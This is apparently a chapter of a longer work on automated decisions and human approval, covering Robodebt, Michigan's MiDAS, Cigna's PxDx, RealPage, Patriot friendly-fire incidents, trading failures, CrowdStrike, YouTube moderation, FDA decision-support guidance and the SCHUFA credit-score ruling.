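Australia's welfare agency had long compared the earnings that people reported to it with the income that employers reported to the tax office. Before 2015, a mismatch could prompt an inquiry. An official would look at the file, ask the person or the employer for payslips, and work out whether the person owed anything. If the official did nothing, no debt arose. The agency had enough staff to pursue only a fraction of the mismatches.

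The Department of Human Services proposed a cheaper method. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and a pilot began that year. The aim was to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the government expected to save more than A$1 billion. In its most automatic form, the scheme worked like this:

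1. The computer compared a person's income in the tax records with the earnings they had reported each fortnight while on benefits.
2. If the tax figure was higher, the agency wrote to the person and asked them to confirm or correct it online.
3. If the person didn't supply other figures, the computer spread the income evenly across the fortnights.
4. It recalculated the benefits on that basis and raised a debt for the difference.

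No official had to approve a debt. The agency left it to the people with the most to lose to stop it, and they could do so only by finding payslips that might be more than five years old, which many no longer had.

#### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a simplified scheme pays a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before their benefit is reduced, and they lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. A student works for half the year (13 fortnights) at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights, the student has no work, correctly reports zero earnings, and receives the full A$500 each time.

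The tax records show A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would fall by 50% × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450. The computer therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, a total debt of A$5,850, although the student owes nothing.

Now compare a worker who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefits for half the year and hid the earnings.

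| | Student | Worker who hid earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight in the other half-year | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income in the tax records | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Earnings reported while on benefits | A$0 | A$0 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt calculated by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

The computer had the same figures for both people, so neither it nor an official using only those figures could have told them apart. The old inquiry was more reliable because the official obtained payslips. Having an official sign the averaged debts would not have made them more reliable.

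Irregular earnings are also common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation that students were particularly exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017 and, according to ANU Reporter, recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

#### Warnings and findings

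The government had legal warnings from the start. In December 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging didn't appear to fit the law, which based benefits on what people earned each fortnight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunal members later rejected averaging in many individual appeals. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised against averaging, in a draft that officials left unfinished.

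Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. But the government kept raising debts by averaging alone until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop and conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then, Mortgage Business reports, it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. It later had to refund what it had collected and pay compensation.

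The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In the preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that it was remarkable how little interest officials had taken in whether the scheme was legal, and how far they had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". One of the commission's 57 recommendations, listed by The Standard, was for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

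The errors lasted because of those savings. A false debt counted as a gain in the budget unless the person managed to contest it, so the agency had little financial reason to look for its mistakes.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. The state's own report, quoted in FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), described a system that would operate "without human intervention". Officials told Michigan Public (2015) that it saved money and rooted out fraud. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project that helped unemployed workers, said MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators.

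Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate covers only the cases in which the computer made the finding alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). Government Technology put the number of people falsely accused in that way at about 20,000, which implies roughly 21,500 computer-only findings.

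The agency was also reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. The error rate for these findings was lower, though still significant. This suggests that staff caught some mistakes, but they may also have handled different kinds of cases.

The results of appeals nearly matched those of the state's review. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals alone would be weak evidence, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal. Many people also missed the deadline to appeal because the agency hadn't properly told them about the accusation.

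When 93% of accusations are false, even a poor reviewer is worth paying. If a false accusation costs the claimant $5,000 and the reviewer catches one error in ten, review saves an average of $465 per case (93% × 10% × $5,000), which would pay for many hours of an official's time. The agency saves much less if it doesn't count the claimant's loss.

Human approval returned in August 2015, when the agency stopped making findings by computer alone. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the agency had promised employees would double-check the system's work. Michigan agreed to wider reforms in 2017 and to a $20 million settlement in 2022. It also chose the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan.

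### Seconds per claim at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, met this requirement with a process called PxDx that left the doctor very little to do. PxDx compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on an approved list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial.

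Payment is therefore automated execution, while denial formally waits for approval. According to internal records obtained by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation working with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They spent about 100 hours in total and worked ten times as fast as the overloaded pharmacy clerk in the earlier example. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and described denying 50 claims in ten seconds.

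At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that individual reviews would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

Automation also made it worthwhile for Cigna to deny small claims. A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had previously paid many of these claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Officials expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A full review would have cost more than that, so the denials saved money only if almost nobody looked at the claims. Robodebt's automation similarly let the government pursue people it had previously lacked the staff to investigate.

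#### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) objected that press reports had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In its longer reply, Cigna said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. It said nobody goes without care, because the check happens after treatment. A doctor's office can correct a wrong code and resubmit the claim, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for denied claims. Cigna added that the savings go to its clients and that the process involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence.

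Much of Cigna's reply is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims checked, Cigna would have checked about five million in two months, which is plausible for an insurer covering 18 million people. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. The reply is weakest on the disputed point, because Cigna maintains that medical directors review the mismatched claims but doesn't explain what they can review in 1.2 seconds.

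A low appeal rate does not show that the denials were right. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. American insurers denied 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to federal data cited by PBS. Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for Nicholas van Terheyden, a doctor. He appealed twice before an outside reviewer ruled, seven months after the test, that it had been necessary.

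Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their policies promised a decision by a medical director, and Cigna argued that its process complied. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed, ruling that the policy wording doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

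That rejection of nominal approval is unusually direct, but it came at an early stage of the case, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The judge also dismissed some claims by three plaintiffs because Cigna presented unrebutted evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on their bills. In August 2026 the two sides were still taking testimony. Under their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the argument over whether the case can cover other patients would continue into March 2027.

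### RealPage's auto-accept setting

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. A property manager can accept or reject each recommendation. The manager can also turn on "auto-accept", which the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defines as a feature that puts a recommended price into effect if it falls within certain limits.

Suppose the limit is a change of 3% either way and the current rent is $1,500. A recommended rent of $1,530, up 2%, takes effect even if the manager does nothing, but one of $1,560, up 4%, needs the manager's approval. As with Robinhood's trading agents, the user's settings determine whether the software only makes recommendations or also carries them out.

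The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that the software used competing landlords' private data to set rents, and that RealPage designed it to align their prices. For example, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor it calculated from competitors' data, but it could recommend one above the matching ceiling.

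Default settings mattered to the government's argument because landlords who reject recommendations can still undercut one another. In headings in its amended complaint (Federal Register, 2025), the government accuses RealPage of making recommendations easy to accept and "more difficult and time-consuming to decline", and of pushing clients towards auto-accept. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the government also alleged that landlords told competitors whether they used auto-accept. A landlord who knows that a rival uses it has less reason to fear being undercut.

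RealPage denied wrongdoing. Its spokesperson Jennifer Bowcock blamed high rents on a housing shortage, Data Privacy + Security Insider reported. According to Ars Technica's *Landlords' go-to tool to set rent prices to be gutted*, RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman complained of "a great deal of misinformation" about the software and told The New York Times that the eventual settlement confirmed that the company's product changes were legal.

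RealPage and the government filed that settlement in November 2025, with no admission of liability. Its main terms are:

- Each landlord must set its own limits for auto-accept, including the largest increase or decrease.
- RealPage may not make recommendations harder to reject, or reward landlords or its own staff when landlords accept them.
- Where the software limits changes in the recommended rent, the limits must be the same for increases and decreases.
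- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' private data when it generates a price. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts for seven, though the government can end it after four.

The government's settlement still allows auto-accept, in which rents change without a person's approval, as long as each landlord has chosen the limits and the software doesn't use competitors' confidential information.

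Renters also sued, and in November 2026 Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved their settlement. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right, according to Angeion Group's official settlement site, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. So no court has tested how much auto-accept itself raised rents. A researcher could estimate this by comparing rents in similar buildings before and after some of them turned the setting on, but would need RealPage's records.

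### What slowed automatic decisions

For decades, the main obstacle to automating these decisions was connecting them to the records. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* explains that managers in the 1970s used decision-support tools to analyse a problem, then carried out the decision in separate software. The tools needed skilled users, and few organisations adopted them. Connecting old records could create new errors. MiDAS decided cases dating back to 2007, and judges who heard appeals repeatedly mentioned problems with its data.

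Exceptions slowed automation where organisations made provision for them. Mortgage lenders kept underwriters for the applications that the software didn't accept. Robodebt assumed by default that earnings were steady, although many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work, and left recipients to prove otherwise.

Court challenges usually worked slowly because an appeal corrects one decision and can leave the rule behind it in place. In Michigan, a judge blamed a fraud finding on a "glitch" in MiDAS in April 2014, but the system kept making findings on its own for another 15 months. In Australia, the government could lose repeated tribunal cases and still average everyone else's income. Class actions and test cases had more effect because they threatened the whole scheme.

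Public anger took time to build as well, partly because people didn't know that a computer had made the decision. Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before ProPublica's report. Robodebt's averaging continued for almost three years even after the first wave of public criticism.

A lender finds out about many of its bad approvals when borrowers stop paying. A benefits office or an insurer may never hear about a wrong decision unless the person complains, so it has to check its decisions itself. A small sample can be enough. If 93% of MiDAS's findings were wrong from the start, a careful check of 20 random cases in the first month would almost certainly have found at least 15 false accusations.

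## Accident reports: what failures changed

When a missile hits a friendly aircraft, an inquiry begins at once, whereas a benefits office can make thousands of wrong decisions before anyone investigates. Accident investigators reconstruct what the machine and the people around it did, sometimes to the second. Their reports help show whether organisations that had automated a task returned it to people after an accident.

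### Patriot missiles

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the Patriot missile system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken shot would have been a minor concern in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the studies that supported this advice.

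Patriot crews switched their system to automatic during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, because intercepting one is too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. Afterwards the Army trusted the system more and trained its crews less. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

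#### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened next:

1. The Tornado began its descent. Its path now matched Patriot's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.
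2. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.
3. Patriot sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because a power failure had disabled its equipment without warning the airmen.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died.

The battery could also have checked a simpler code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was flying nearby.

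By the Ministry's account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so the case looks more like nominal approval than a machine acting alone. They had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. However, Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available at less than ten seconds. That was too short to query the neighbouring battery by radio, though a minute might have been enough.

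#### The F/A-18

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so as soon as someone made a launcher ready, it would fire at any target the computer had accepted.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot. Commanders had added an approval step, but the officer giving approval didn't realise that the order would cause a launch.

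#### Who could fire afterwards

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in war, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. In 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve shots.

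The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also recommended more control by operators. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, eight clearly successful and one probably so, amid 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot's two mistaken shots amounted to one per 20,500 flights, but they made up 18% of its 11 engagements because real targets were so rare. In a mass missile attack, a much larger share of the same computer's engagements would be correct, and pausing for approval would be far more dangerous. The board also noted that an American aircraft had fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy battery, so people made this kind of error too.

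The Army changed its training and added people to the decision chain, with limited success. When it later tested new software and a new command centre meant to give crews a better picture of the sky, Hawley found that mistaken shots, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. In a later paper, Hawley argues that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require.

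### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the report by the two American market regulators. The summary begins with a large fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tracking the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

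The fund chose to sell through an algorithm rather than use a broker or enter its orders by hand. The algorithm was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, it would sell 9,000, even though there were no new buyers.

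| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling in a market that is already falling |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast trading firms that had been buying start to sell too, and the futures price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer stops futures trading for five seconds |
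| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling |

The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similar programme, partly by hand. This time it took about 20 minutes.

Individual shares did worse than the futures. Many trading firms had software that stopped automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could decide whether to continue. Some staff suspected faulty data, and others feared a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew, and those that switched to manual trading couldn't keep up with the volume. Some shares sold for a penny because so few buyers were left, while others sold for $100,000. People were briefly back in charge, and their caution, though reasonable for each firm, made the shortage of buyers worse. The exchange's automatic five-second pause worked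 better.

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below pre-crash levels. From June, exchanges paused trading in many large companies' shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators later replaced these circuit breakers with price bands that block trades outside a set range. None of these measures required a person to approve orders, which the competition to trade faster had already made impractical.

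The official account wasn't complete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, and alleged that the orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders.

### Knight Capital

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market-access rule, which it had proposed before the Flash Crash. The rule required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits, before they reach an exchange. It was already in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

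The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that Knight used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to market at high speed. In late July a technician put new code on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. A 2005 change had also stopped the old function from detecting when it had filled an order.

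From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show Knight's limits or generate alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight lost about $10 million a minute during the fault.

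Knight's staff could have disconnected the software at any time, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to do so. A firm can lose a great deal of money if its staff have to diagnose a fault before they stop the software. The SEC mainly criticized the lack of automatic limits. For example, the account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block any orders.

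Knight paid a $12 million fine and had to hire an outside consultant to review its controls. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, it was the first case under the rule. The settlement did not require people to approve orders one by one.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's mistaken order in May 2022 passed through the kind of human check that Knight's orders lacked. A trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the figure into the field for the number of units, creating a $444 billion order.

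Citigroup's software blocked $255 billion of the order outright. It also showed the trader a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The software allowed the trader to dismiss them all without reading them, and the trader did so. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the order, and share prices across Europe had briefly fallen.

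The sale required approval under the inaction test, but the approval step did not prevent the error. Cancelling the order prevented more than 99% of the sales that the automatic block had let through. A trader who sees prices collapsing has better evidence of a mistake than one reading a long list of warnings that look routine. The doctors who dismissed most of their drug alerts had a similar problem with warnings.

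In 2024 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. They criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order. A simple block would have been enough, since the order was more than 7,000 times its intended size.

### CrowdStrike and the speed of attacks

Makers of security software send out updates automatically because attacks can spread faster than people can respond. The standard example is Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that appeared in January 2003. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed its spread and found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, which is more than a hundredfold increase per minute. Slammer infected about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

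CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers frequent updates describing new patterns of attack. Customers could delay new versions of the program itself, but these smaller updates went to everyone at once. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update. It relied on 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed with it.

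CrowdStrike's automatic checker had a bug and passed the update. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

Slammer is a poor argument for sending out CrowdStrike's update so quickly. The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and an hour's delay would probably have done little harm. Slammer exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. Installing that fix automatically would have protected many victims, even if it had taken a week.

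CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages, starting with its own machines and a small group of early users, and checks for problems before going further. Customers can set a general policy to receive updates later, without having to approve each one. If the first stage had reached 1% of the affected computers and the company had stopped there, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In the earlier inequality, staging increases d, the cost of delay, but makes L much smaller.

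### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic. Software had long flagged most of the videos that YouTube removed, but reviewers normally confirmed many of the removals first. YouTube then let the software remove more videos without human review. It warned that this would cause more mistakes, and it mostly did not penalize accounts for videos that no reviewer had seen.

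| 2020 | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos restored after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 |
| April–June | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 |

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about half. In September, YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human reviewers because the software had removed too many harmless videos.

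This is close to a natural experiment, since the pandemic forced the change. But with fewer reviewers, YouTube had to risk removing too much or too little, and it chose to remove too much on subjects such as violent extremism and child safety. Some of the extra removals therefore came from stricter settings and might have happened even with a full staff. The true error rate is also unknown, because people appealed fewer than 3% of removals.

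The software continued to remove some videos by itself after the reviewers came back and resumed reviewing the harder cases, such as deciding whether a violent clip is propaganda or news.

### When approval came back

| Case | Main change afterwards | Where authority went |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | The Air Force had to authorise each shot | To people |
| Flash Crash | Automatic pauses, then price bands | To a second machine |
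| Knight Capital | Enforcement of automatic limits on orders | To a second machine |
| Citigroup | Fines for lacking a hard block | To a second machine |
| CrowdStrike | Staged releases and more choice for customers | Mostly to automatic checks |
| YouTube | Reviewers returned | Partly to people |

Automatic limits were the main response in four of the six cases. In all four, a simple measurement could have revealed the error, because a price had collapsed, an order was absurdly large, or computers were crashing. The harm also grew with the number of trades or machines, so stopping early would have prevented most of it.

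Limits of this kind would have helped much less with Patriot, because a single mistaken shot can kill an aircrew. A simple numerical limit also can't separate propaganda from news. Organisations brought back human approval where recognising a mistake took information or judgement that the machine lacked. A short delay was also usually acceptable for YouTube, though often not for Patriot. The Air Force could insist on approval partly because so few missiles were coming.

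However, six famous accidents can't show how organisations usually respond, because official reports exist only for failures that somebody noticed and considered serious. Some smaller failures are on record only because a larger one led investigators to look for them. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally using test data in live trading. According to the SEC, it fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems had similar weaknesses. Patriot crews reported close calls in 1991, and tests before 2003 showed that the computer sometimes misidentified aircraft, but the Army kept using automatic mode. Authority didn't move in these earlier cases. If they are typical, organisations change much less after a failure than the table suggests.

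The reports also over-represent sudden accidents. The Robodebt debts and Michigan's false fraud findings built up more slowly, and adding cases like these would increase the share in which people regained some control. The preference for automatic limits may therefore apply only to fast systems.

Secrecy limits the evidence on other cases. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, lists later friendly-fire incidents, including three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March 2026 and an F-16 that another American aircraft hit in December, but gives no details of how automated those shots were.

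Companies have little reason to publicise small failures either. A bank wouldn't appear in the table if it quietly returned to manual approval after a minor error, or if its automatic limit stopped a bad order before anyone outside noticed.

A fairer sample would come from records that organisations keep whether or not anyone was harmed. For example, American exchanges have to report system disruptions to the SEC, and pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA. A researcher could draw incidents at random from such records and note whether the organisation restored human approval, added an automatic limit or changed nothing. If organisations restored approval as often as they added limits, even in fast systems, the pattern in these six cases would reflect which accidents attract inquiries more than what failures change.

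## Statutes and rulings: who is liable when no human approves

The rules about who bears the loss after an accident affect whether organisations automate. By the earlier inequality, a firm may keep a reviewer who catches almost nothing if the reviewer's signature moves part of the loss to someone else. Regulation can have a similar effect if it exempts systems that only advise. The law can also encourage organisations to let machines act rather than only advise, by protecting people who let a machine act or by making firms pay for failing to install one.

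### American software that only advises doctors

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises professionals. The agency's guidance on the exemption, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

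1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

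Software that changes a dose automatically fails the third criterion because it does more than recommend. Much purely advisory software also fails. A program that points out a suspicious shadow on an X-ray fails the first criterion, and one that advises patients fails the third. Software that interprets a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a device even if it doesn't control an insulin pump, because the stream counts as a "pattern", whereas a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information. Vaccination reminders and drug interaction alerts can qualify for the exemption.

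The FDA also excludes software meant for urgent decisions from the exemption, reasoning that a professional probably won't have time to check the advice. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, and expects this to get worse under time pressure. The maker of an urgent warning system therefore faces device regulation even if a doctor approves every action. Limiting the system to advice wouldn't earn the maker the exemption, and the delay from waiting for a doctor is a good reason to automate the action.

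The FDA revised its 2022 guidance twice in January 2026, on the 6th and the 29th. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, compares the first revision with the 2022 text. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the word "recommendations" in the law to mean that software should offer a list of options, even where only one made medical sense. On the ten-level scale, this favoured levels 2 and 3 over level 4, at which the computer suggests one action. The FDA still interprets the law this way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met.

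The guidance's examples show how small a change can bring the software back under regulation.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a particular antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
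| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death in the 90 days or year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to guide an immediate response |

Covington explains that the FDA kept its policy on urgent software but moved the exclusion from the third criterion to the fourth, which answered a complaint about its reading of the statute. The agency still hasn't defined "time-critical" or explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The 6 January version also left open how the criteria apply to chatbots for doctors and AI-written prescription renewals.

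The fourth criterion asks whether the software is designed to let a doctor review the basis for its suggestions. The maker keeps its exemption even if a doctor accepts every suggestion within two seconds, as long as the explanation was available to read. The exemption therefore gives makers a reason to keep review possible, but it can't ensure that doctors review the suggestions.

### When a credit score is the decision

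Under European law, more depends on what the human decision-maker does with the advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

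A lender that refuses loans by computer must meet these conditions, but it was less clear whether they also bind a company that only sells the lender a score. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a woman, identified as OQ, whose loan application a lender had rejected after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say how it weighted the information. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

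A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU court whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The judges worked through the three conditions in Article 22 and then tested the result against the law's purpose:

1. There must be a "decision". The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble includes "a measure" that significantly affects someone, and the judges held that this was broad enough to cover calculating a credit score.
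2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computer produced the score by profiling.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asked a bank for a loan, a score that was too low led to refusal in almost all cases.
4. A narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

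The judges concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, and the person doesn't have to object first.

SCHUFA's score is decision support under the inaction test, because no loan is refused until the bank refuses it. The judges instead looked at how often the bank departed from the computer's result. Their ruling treats the agency as the decision-maker when the bank's approval is only a formality, so two companies cannot avoid the law by splitting one decision between them.

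#### Proving that the score decided

The ruling didn't make every credit score unlawful. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains. The Wiesbaden judges had doubted that it did, because the German rule covered the use of scores but not their creation.

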